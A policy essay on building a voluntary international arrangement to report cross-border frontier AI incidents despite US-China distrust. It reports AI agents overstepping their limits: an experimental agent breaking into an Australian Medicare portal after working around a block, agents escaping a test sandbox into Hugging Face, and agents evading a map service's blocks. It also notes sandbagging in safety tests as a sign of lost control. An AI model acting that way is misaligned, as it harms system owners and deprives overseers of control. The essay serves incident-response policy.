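# Designing a rapid international response to frontier AI incidents when major powers distrust each other

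## Frontier AI incidents that cross borders, and what a response arrangement is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that run on them. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in steps, by opening websites, writing code or operating other software. In 2026, several companies disclosed that their agents had entered, or tried to enter, computer systems without the owners' permission. Some of those owners were in other countries, and one was a foreign government.

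One proposed answer is a response arrangement, a voluntary, time-limited agreement under which governments warn each other of serious frontier AI incidents and act together while an incident lasts. Governments would commit to much less than they would under a treaty on how companies may build AI. Such an arrangement is hardest for governments that distrust each other. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though they have published few details.

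### An agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its actions led OpenAI to apologize publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

According to the company's statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had the ordinary task of finding out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When it had trouble getting the figure, it found a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with data on Australia's public health insurance. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server,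 still looking for the figure. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the defence minister, Richard Marles, gave an assurance that the portal holds aggregate figures and no individual's claims, bank details or medical history.

The dates come from a press conference and from messages tabled in parliament. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the government's account to reporters on 24 September, and his office published the transcript as *Press conference* (2026). In November the minister responsible for Services Australia, which runs the portal, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets these out in order, in Australian time, which puts the breach on 19 June rather than the 18 June Albanese gave.

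| Date in 2026 | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent enters the portal. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government notices. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia takes security tips from the public. |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox. |
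| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre. |
| About 18 September | The agency tells its minister, Katy Gallagher. |
| 19 September | Word reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach. |

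The news took 92 days to get from the server to the prime minister's office. Nobody knew for roughly the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew for 29 days before Australia did, and the news took another nine days to move through the Australian government.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as attributing its month of silence to "validating and investigating the facts". *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company had wanted to give the government a full account, and later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay did not make its notice accurate. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, meaning passwords or keys. Less than three weeks later,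 its public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. First notices in computer security normally need correcting, so they might as well be sent early.

An email describing a flaw that was still open went to a public mailbox, where nobody read it for about 35 hours. The Prime Minister of Australia objected to the use of that route as much as to the delay. Such a delay can give attackers time to exploit a flaw. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

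Marles called the breach's impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. HeadTopics reported that the agent had broken no current Australian law. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to require companies to report such breaches within a set time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI looked for past breaches because some of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had been measuring how well its models could hack in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet. It had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into both OpenAI's own research infrastructure and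 Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described this as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test problems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents also used login details that other organisations had left exposed, so the incident affected more than the two companies.

There had been signs in May, when agents used an internal software tool in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July, when they compromised the same tool and caused an outage. Both events stayed within OpenAI, and outsiders had no reason to hear of them.

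According to OpenAI's report, the company detected the strange behaviour and investigated it. But the public first heard about the incident from Hugging Face, and OpenAI confirmed it five days later, as Smalley and Greig noted. In the Medicare case, Albanese also spoke publicly before the company did. In both cases, the victim disclosed the incident before the operator did, though the operator held the records that could explain what had happened.

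Other cases came to light around the same time. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, after a report that a swarm of them had taken over a German wiki (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, said in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, which it has not named. Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents, according to Jose and Thomas.

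### Agents on Tencent's cloud

All of those companies are American, which partly reflects who discloses incidents. In October 2026 a loose group of researchers called Swarmchasers published evidence of similar conduct on infrastructure that they linked to Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. Between 28 September and 8 October, agents there repeatedly tried to get data out of Amap, the map service of Tencent's rival Alibaba. The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports 2,818 recorded attempts, most of which failed. The data they sought was trivial, such as which entrance most visitors to Chengdu Zoo use. When Amap blocked the agents, they looked for ways around the block, much as the agent in the Medicare portal had done. The researchers found no sign that the agents had breached Amap's main defences.

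Tencent responded two days after the researchers published their full report. It said that it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models, that the activity did not come from its own Hunyuan models, and that "some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (2026). It also said that its review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination, and that it was tightening network controls and monitoring. One of the agents' tasks concerned a cancer statistics dashboard in British Columbia, so a Chinese company's test had reached a Canadian province's health data. This appears to be the first time a major Chinese company has acknowledged such an incident. It was far less serious than the break-in at Hugging Face, and a single case cannot show how often Chinese agents misbehave, but it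 is evidence that the problem is not confined to one country's laboratories.

Before Tencent commented, the evidence linking it to the agents was weak. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) listed three weaknesses: anyone can rent space on Tencent's cloud, the intermediary server's name, which pointed to Tencent, was self-reported, and no record identified the model. The researchers then left a hidden message asking the agents what they were, and several replied that they were Claude. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*, the researchers doubted this after studying how the agents wrote. They thought it more likely that Tencent had given the agents instructions like those in Anthropic's coding software, which tell a model to call itself "Claude Code". An official who had seen only the agents'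 replies might have concluded that an American company was raiding a Chinese one.

### Incident, crisis, loss of control

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Nguyen (2025) distinguishes incidents from emergencies and crises, a distinction that matters because they call for different procedures. An emergency requires immediate action, but ordinary procedures are still enough: the company shuts a system down, and the national cyber agency does its usual work. An AI crisis is one or more incidents that are too severe or too fast for ordinary procedures to handle. None of the cases described so far was a crisis. The 2026 cases are evidence that incidents happen, that they cross borders and that news of them spreads slowly. How governments would behave in a crisis has to be inferred from other fields.

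Even the lowest of these grades has an unclear boundary. OpenAI's review found activity at three Australian sites besides the Medicare portal. At one, its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system. According to IT-Online, the company said it was unclear how much of that information should have been open. Marles described the activity at all three sites as "entirely normal". If an allied government and a cooperative company can disagree about such activity, rival powers will disagree about more cases.

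Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' authority in a way they cannot promptly stop. The Medicare agent plainly acted outside OpenAI's authority. It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have stopped it, because nobody at the company knew of the problem until long after the run ended. An arrangement that responds only to proven loss of control could therefore miss such an incident, at least while it is happening.

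Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's safeguards, so the theft of weights can be an incident even if no AI agent has misbehaved.

### Why an accident can look like an attack

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an incident and whether it was deliberate. With AI agents, the second is often harder to establish. The owner of a breached server can see the commands that arrived and the addresses they came from. But the task the agent was working on, which distinguishes an accident from an attack, is in the records of the company that ran it. The Medicare logs would have shown repeated attempts to get past a block, then entry, then files written to a government machine. A foreign intelligence service might leave much the same traces. At Albanese's press conference, a journalist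 asked whether a state actor was behind the incident.

Australia could accept the innocent explanation because OpenAI offered it and is based in an allied country. If the same agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server that same morning in June, Chinese investigators who found the intrusion in July would have traced it to a leading American AI company that did not yet know about it. A truthful American official would have had nothing to tell them, and one who denied any involvement in good faith would have had to retract the denial in August.

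A state that used AI agents to break into a rival's network could claim, as an innocent state would, that a test had gone wrong. The rival could not check this without access to the operator's records. Every real accident makes the excuse more plausible, so governments have reason to want a way to back their explanations with evidence soon after an incident.

A model's nationality also does not reveal who is using it. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which, it said, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to infiltrate about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. If Anthropic was right, Chinese operators attacked foreign targets with an American tool. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused people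 of using dubious studies to scare regulators into acting against open models, and that another critic circulated the objection that Anthropic's paper asserted the Chinese link without technical proof. The dispute shows that people who suspect a private company's motives give little weight to its attribution, and a rival government will usually be among them.

### Why the United States and China distrust each other over AI

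The longest-running dispute is over chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, arguing that this technology would strengthen China's armed forces. China sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold back its economy. The second dispute is over distillation, which means training a new model on the output of an existing one. American officials and companies have long alleged that Chinese developers copy their models this way. Distillation is hard to prevent or prove because it requires only asking the existing model many questions, not stealing its weights. American accusations of copying came up again in September 2026, and China denied them. The Tencent reports show how easily an incident gets drawn into this dispute. NDTV noted a remote possibility that the agents called themselves Claude because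 their models had learned from text that Claude wrote.

Each government also fears falling behind the other, so it will hesitate to share a full account of what an agent did, which would reveal what the model can do and where its owner's defences failed. It will also suspect that a request to pause a system is an attempt to gain ground. But neither government gains from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and companies in both countries now run agents that stray beyond their intended limits. That shared interest is narrow, but it does not depend on either side giving up the chip controls or conceding anything about distillation.

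### The parts of a response arrangement

A response arrangement applies only to governments that opt in, and members can choose whether to take part in each response. Each member names a point of contact, an office that sends and answers alerts at any hour. Members agree in advance on a list of triggers, which are conditions that call for an alert or further action. One example is an AI agent from one country entering a government system in another.

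Members send an alert to inform each other of an incident without asking for joint action. Most incidents would lead only to an alert. If one is serious enough, members decide on activation, which starts a joint response to that incident. They might share technical evidence, ask companies to suspend a system, or agree on what to tell the public. A stand-down decision ends the response. A sunset clause ends the whole arrangement on a set date unless the members renew it, so a government can try it without committing permanently.

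Under this scheme, the response to the Medicare breach would have gone roughly as follows. In mid-August, with the facts still incomplete, OpenAI tells an American office what it has found. The American point of contact alerts its Australian counterpart, which has staff on duty and knows which agency runs the portal. Australia closes the flaw that day. The two governments see no need for activation, and the matter ends as a minor incident with a short written record.

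That version depends on a company telling a government what it knows, which no agreement between governments can ensure by itself. For the first 83 of the 92 days, no one had told the Australian government anything, and the information, once it existed, was held within OpenAI. A point of contact in Canberra could have shortened the last nine days. Shortening the first 83 would have required OpenAI to report to a government in August, and to notice the incident in June.

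## Choosing what to cover when governments disagree about AI safety

Australia would have wanted an alert about the agent in its Medicare portal whatever its views on regulating AI. A response arrangement needs a rule, settled in advance, that covers such events. A rule based on threats to "AI safety" would be unclear because governments mean different things by the phrase, and the United States and Britain have dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes.

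### What governments mean by AI safety

The United States now treats AI safety mainly as a matter of national security. In 2025 the government renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. That year's AI Action Plan recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to managing AI risks. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) connects these changes with a suspicion among some Republicans that people often use the phrase "AI safety" as cover for left-wing social aims. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days'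 access to the most capable models before release. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the national cyber agency in charge and rules out compulsory licensing.

Britain moved in the same direction when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation.

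The European Union still ties safety to fundamental rights. Its AI Act bans some uses of AI as an unacceptable risk and places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months but let its transparency rules take effect in August. The contrast with Washington was clear in July at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to Tanner and colleagues, the EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The American delegate spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

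Chinese officials treat human control as central to AI safety and link it to social order and economic development. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which a mostly Chinese group wrote for the China-led organisation, lists the government's own texts, including a safety framework that addresses loss of control and rules on labelling AI-generated content. The labelling rules fit a long-standing official concern with social stability. The report also calls for a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls as a zero-sum policy. A Chinese diplomat who signed up to "AI safety" might therefore expect chip restrictions to come up, and an American one would refuse to discuss them.

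The main question for India and many developing countries is access. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (GCSP, 2026) describes them as concerned with who can use frontier models and on what conditions. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. One reason is that the United States has about 75 per cent, and China about 15 per cent, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN's scientific panel. A government with almost none of that power gains little from a safety agreement that only restrains the countries that have it, and may fear one that gives those countries grounds to withhold their models.

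### One agreement under two names

In September 2026 the United States and China could not agree even on what to call the technology. On 22 September President Trump announced that his administration would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. He then met President Xi Jinping in Washington, and both governments published the results of the meeting on 26 September.

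The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's list of outcomes has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). The American fact sheet also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese list includes no such agreement. When asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American choice of words, and it neither confirmed nor denied Trump's remark that Xi seemed to like the term (The Straits Times, *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*).

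The quarrel was harmless because everyone understood that both names referred to the same technology. It would matter more if somebody took the American term literally. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, which the agent in the Medicare portal was not. A government that wanted to keep an embarrassing accident quiet could therefore argue that no SI incident had occurred. Neither published text defines an incident, so neither could be used to refute this. Still, the two governments agreed to set up the channel without sharing a name for its subject, which suggests that they could also do without a shared definition of safety.

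### A definition or a list of events

The main design choice is whether members agree on what AI safety means and cover whatever threatens it, or agree only on a short list of events that every member wants to hear about for its own reasons.

A definition would cover events that nobody foresaw and give officials a purpose to guide them in unclear cases. But the United States would not sign a definition broad enough for every government named above, because it would include biased algorithms, chip exports and access to data centres. Narrowing the definition enough for the United States to sign would leave out what most developing countries care about.

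Governments have to agree on much less if they only list the incidents to cover, because each can have its own reason for including an incident. Suppose the list includes an AI agent breaking into a government system abroad. American officials would want to know because the intruder might be a spy, Chinese officials because a machine had escaped human control, and Europeans because it might have reached personal data. A small country might want to know because it has few people who could find the intruder. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues more generally that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring strategic rivals together.

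But members can sign the same list and still disagree about whether something on it has happened, because they may judge its severity differently. Even within Australia's cabinet, the prime minister called the Medicare breach unacceptable while the defence minister called its impact relatively minor. Numerical thresholds can reduce such disagreement but will not eliminate it.

Disagreement over cause is harder to handle, and the wording of the list can make it worse. GCSP's article proposes a standard definition of a critical incident with six entries:

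- theft of model weights
- autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm
- failure of biological safeguards
- deception that bypasses safety measures
- behaviour outside intended limits
- a significant loss of control

Each entry on the list of covered incidents should describe what the first person to notice could report that day, and leave the explanation for later. Outsiders can sometimes observe a theft or a damaged network, but deception is a conclusion about why a model acted as it did, and usually only its developer has the records needed to reach it. "Behaviour outside intended limits" is too broad, because it would cover almost everything that agents did wrong in 2026, including Tencent's agents repeatedly querying a map service to find the busiest entrance to a zoo.

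Intent raises a similar problem, because an entry that covers only accidents makes a government that sends an alert vouch for its own innocence before it has the facts, while one that covers only attacks makes the alert an accusation. The safest wording leaves out intent and describes only the event, such as an agent entering a system from a particular address at a particular time. Some alerts will then concern operations that later turn out to be deliberate, and a state could send an early alert as cover for one. Members would probably do better to accept that than to argue about motive in the first hours.

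### How far the major powers agree on extreme risks

Several groups say that much of the list already exists. The most developed proposal is the Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a 90-page report from a think tank in Mumbai, launched in Geneva on 6 July. It proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks that would leave most regulation to each country and deal only with the most severe dangers. The ICT4Peace Foundation, which co-hosted the launch, summarises the four risks it covers:

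- **Cyberattacks.** AI could find software flaws and run attacks in several stages by itself. The authors worry especially about AI in the systems that warn of nuclear attack and control nuclear weapons, where it could leave leaders less time to decide.
- **Biological and chemical weapons.** Models can help people without training write laboratory instructions of nearly expert quality.
- **Mass persuasion.** Generative AI could run influence campaigns of unprecedented size.
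- **Irreversible loss of human control.** The signs would include systems that copy themselves, acquire resources or deliberately underperform in safety tests.

The compact also includes a role for countries that buy AI instead of building it, which could use procurement rules, certification and the size of their markets to demand safe products. Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president, said at the launch that countries could also agree to keep a register of dangerous incidents. This would be similar to the record that a response arrangement would produce.

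GCSP's article describes these as risks "nobody disputes". That is nearly right for biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Covering cyberattacks also has strong official support, since the American order of June 2026 centers on cybersecurity.

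The claim is wrong for mass persuasion. The American government has asked for references to misinformation to be removed from its own risk guide, and Britain's institute has stopped working on freedom of speech. The claim is partly right for loss of control, which appears in Chinese policy and in a Californian law on reporting incidents. Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, though in November he also said that "we have to watch it".

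Some of the evidence for agreement is also weaker than it appears. The article credits China and the United Arab Emirates with frontier risk frameworks, but the documents it describes include one from a Shanghai laboratory and one from G42, an Emirati company. Its American examples include a discussion draft in Congress. These documents show what experts and legislators worry about, but that is weaker evidence of agreement than a commitment by a head of government would be.

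The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for more than the compact does. It urges governments to ban certain uses and behaviours of AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Politicians, scientists and other public figures launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with about 200 signatures, and it now has more than 300. The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, endorse no specific bans. According to the *Global Call*, the same six subjects came up at all of their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

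With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement. The campaign had also described more modest steps for the end of 2026, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing states opening them. The nearest thing is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September with 22 endorsements. It calls on governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and to explore a new UN institution, but it is not binding and opens no negotiations. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) does not list the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories. Refresher's *Svetoví lídri varujú pred nekontrolovaným vývojom AI. Žiadajú záväzné bezpečnostné pravidlá* also names Japan and India as absent.

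Governments, researchers and large AI companies meeting in Paris on 9 November pledged to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop a global framework and gave them another year, according to *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026).

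The campaign's failure to get its bans is weak evidence about whether a list of events would work, because a red line obliges a government to stop something, while a listed event obliges it only to tell others that the event has happened. The campaign's website lists Vice President Vance among the leaders who favour binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his 2025 speech in Paris against restricting AI. Trump said in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". An American official could agree with both Vance's speech and Trump's statement and still want Beijing to call about stolen model weights.

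### Military AI

Smaller countries and the neighbours of military powers would gain most if the arrangement covered military AI, because another country's malfunctioning weapon could harm them even if they had none of their own. Some governments want to go much further. At a New York forum co-sponsored by six governments in September 2026, ministers urged states to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

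The United States and China would almost certainly refuse to report failures of military AI agents, because a rival would learn from the alert what the agent was for and how it failed. Their leaders did agree in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in China in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But that understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, as the American broadcaster VOA pointed out, so officials have no written standard for deciding what to report.

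In September the armed forces of the United States and China agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. A response arrangement could leave military systems to that channel, which would make the two countries more likely to join.

The exclusion needs careful wording, because armed forces use commercial models. An American memorandum of June 2026 orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. The same model might run in a hospital and in a command centre, so members would have to exclude systems by who operates them. Even then, a government whose network is under attack cannot tell whether the agent inside it belongs to a company or an army. It should be free to ask, and the other side should be free to move the question to the military channel without saying why, because otherwise any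 refusal to answer would effectively admit that the agent was military.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Rival armies would be more likely to agree to work on such scenarios together than to alert each other to real failures.

### Deepfakes and political content

Governments worried about elections or public order would gain from alerts about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound). China already requires labels on AI-generated content, and the World Internet Conference cites a 118 per cent rise in deepfake activity in 2024. The United States would refuse to cover deepfakes on free speech grounds, and Britain might well do the same.

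Their objection has some force. If the list included political content, a government could report a satirical video by its exiled critics as an AI incident and ask other members to help remove it. Democracies would then have to take part in censorship or ignore alerts, and a habit of ignoring alerts would damage the whole arrangement. One narrow use is worth keeping. If a fake recording of a leader announcing an attack begins to spread, the points of contact can ask each other whether it is genuine without taking a position on what people may say.

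### Copied models and open-weight models

A rule requiring members to report model distillation would benefit American companies. In spring 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). China rejects such accusations and would refuse to join an arrangement that collected them. A quick warning would also achieve little, since distillation is a commercial dispute that goes on for months.

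Stolen weights are different because a model running without its safeguards endangers even countries with no stake in the commercial dispute. Every government with a frontier developer, including China's, stands to lose from such theft. A government whose spies took the weights will not report the theft, but an alert from the victim would still warn everyone else.

The list should cover attacks that use any kind of AI model, but not the release of open-weight models. Developers publish the weights of these models for anyone to download, so there is nothing to steal. Countries worried about misuse might still want an alert whenever someone releases a powerful one. China would resist, since its companies publish many of the best, and so would poorer countries that rely on free models. Releases are also lawful and public, so other governments already know about them, but they may not know when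 someone has used such a model in an attack. Members should expect less from a joint response to an attack that used an open-weight model, because no company can switch off copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Harms without a single event

Some of the harms that worry people most build up slowly. The UN's scientific panel documented links between severe mental health problems and chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. Other people fear job losses or a widening gap between countries with and without AI. European and developing countries would gain if the response covered such harms, because their governments would have a stronger claim to the major powers' attention.

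Few governments would object to studying gradual problems such as a decline in hiring, but there is no specific moment to send an alert about them, and a duty officer can't respond to them overnight. The UN dialogue, which meets again in New York in May 2027, suits them better. Leaving them out of the alert system has a political drawback, because the remaining list will look like the worries of countries that own frontier models. Help with investigating incidents would give other countries a more practical reason to join.

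### A sample list

The list below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. Each entry describes something an official could report before knowing who was to blame.

| Event | Why other members would want to know | What they might still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent run from one member's territory enters a government or essential-service system in another without permission | The victim can close the flaw, and the country of origin can explain itself before others assume an attack | Whether the owner had left the system open |
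| The unpublished weights of a frontier model leak, or someone steals them | Whoever has them can run the model without safeguards | Who took them, and whether the model counts as frontier |
| Operators cannot promptly stop an AI agent, or it copies itself to computers outside their control | Copies may already be running abroad | How long the operators must fail before the entry applies |
| Investigators find that someone used a frontier model to work on a biological or chemical weapon | The people or materials involved may have crossed a border | How much the model really helped |
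| AI agents disrupt power, health care, payments or communications in more than one member country | Other members may run the same vulnerable software | Whether the agents acted alone or people directed them |

The list leaves out political content, distillation, the publication of weights and systems that armed forces operate. A member could still send an alert about something not on the list, but others could ignore it without breaking any promise. When the sunset clause comes due, members could add or remove entries.

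The first entry would have called for an alert about the Medicare breach, but not about Tencent's failed attempts to get data from a Chinese rival. The break-in at Hugging Face, the most serious of the 2026 cases, would qualify only if members agreed that essential services include a platform that developers around the world depend on. They would need to settle that before the next such break-in.

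## Choosing between a short-term voluntary arrangement and a treaty

Governments could put the same list of events into a joint statement by their leaders, an agreement between agencies or a treaty. The legal form affects how soon they can agree and how much each can rely on the others afterwards.

### Four legal forms

A political commitment is a public promise without legal force, such as the 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese leaders on nuclear weapons. That understanding came in November, a year after the two countries' first high-level talks on AI, held near San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

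A memorandum between agencies sets out how they will work together. The American and British AI safety institutes signed one in April 2024, five months after their governments announced the institutes. A narrow notification treaty creates a legal duty to report certain events, while a comprehensive treaty would also restrict how companies develop AI.

| Form | Time to agree | What it binds | How others check | How a member leaves |
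|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | Weeks to about a year | Leaders' reputations | Usually only by what they can see for themselves | By announcement, or by no longer answering |
| Memorandum between agencies | Months, once each side has chosen an agency | The procedures of the agencies that sign | Test calls and shared logs | Written notice, usually short |
| Narrow notification treaty | Six months at best, often years | States, which must report listed events | Mostly their own monitoring | Formal notice, one year under the 1986 nuclear accident convention |
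| Comprehensive treaty | Usually years | States, and through them companies' training runs, chips and research | Inspections, chip tracking and intelligence | Formal notice, three months under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

An agreement's legal force and its strictness are separate choices. The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme was only a political commitment, but it gave international inspectors access to Iranian plants. The 1986 convention is binding law but provides for no inspections. The Iran deal's lack of legal force did make it easy to leave, and President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 simply by announcing it.

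Comprehensive treaties are slow to negotiate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) notes that the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arsenals followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. In the United States, a treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI assessed catastrophic AI risks for the US government, calls a treaty a non-starter for that reason in Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*.

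The best start for a response arrangement is probably a political commitment by leaders, with a memorandum between agencies to carry it out. The United States and China have the political commitment, but the memorandum may take longer than the table suggests because each government has to decide which agency will represent it. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least nine Chinese ministries, agencies and networks with a stake in the subject and finds none with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. American agencies are competing for the same role. The Asia Society expects the process between the two countries to take at least one to two years.

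### The nuclear accident convention of 1986

Governments agreed on the best-known notification treaty very quickly, after a disaster. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, staff at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radioactive material from Chernobyl. Moscow issued a short statement that evening.

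On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international system of prompt warnings. Government experts drafted a text in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August. The member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

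The drafters could build on voluntary guidelines for reporting such accidents, which the IAEA had published in 1985, and the agency already had the staff to run a warning system. The convention needed only three states to join before it entered into force, and others could apply it provisionally before they ratified it.

When an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, the treaty requires the country responsible to notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add details as they become available, including the assumed cause, the weather and the measures it has taken. Each member names a point of contact that is available at all times.

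The convention covers releases that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state but sets no numerical threshold, so the country where an accident happens first judges whether it qualifies. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and there is no penalty for failing to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which researchers traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident there was the source, and no country has accepted responsibility. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were harmless, so it is unclear whether any country had a duty to report.

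An agreement to report AI incidents would be harder to run than one for nuclear accidents in two respects. Fallout sets off detectors in other countries, which makes a large accident hard to hide, whereas Australia did not notice the agent in its Medicare portal until OpenAI wrote to it. The Soviet state also owned its reactors, while a government required to report AI incidents would depend on private companies to tell it about them.

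### Why a response arrangement should be easier to agree

A response arrangement avoids the demands that the United States and China are stuck on. Neither would have to limit what its companies develop, give foreign inspectors access to model weights, or accept the other's view of how dangerous AI is. Until an incident happened, membership would require little more than some duty officers and a few exercises.

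Events in September 2026 fit this argument. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown, Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media called it a ploy to delay China. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reported both reactions and expected no breakthrough at the coming summit. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) also thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation. Within days, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, which set no limits on AI development.

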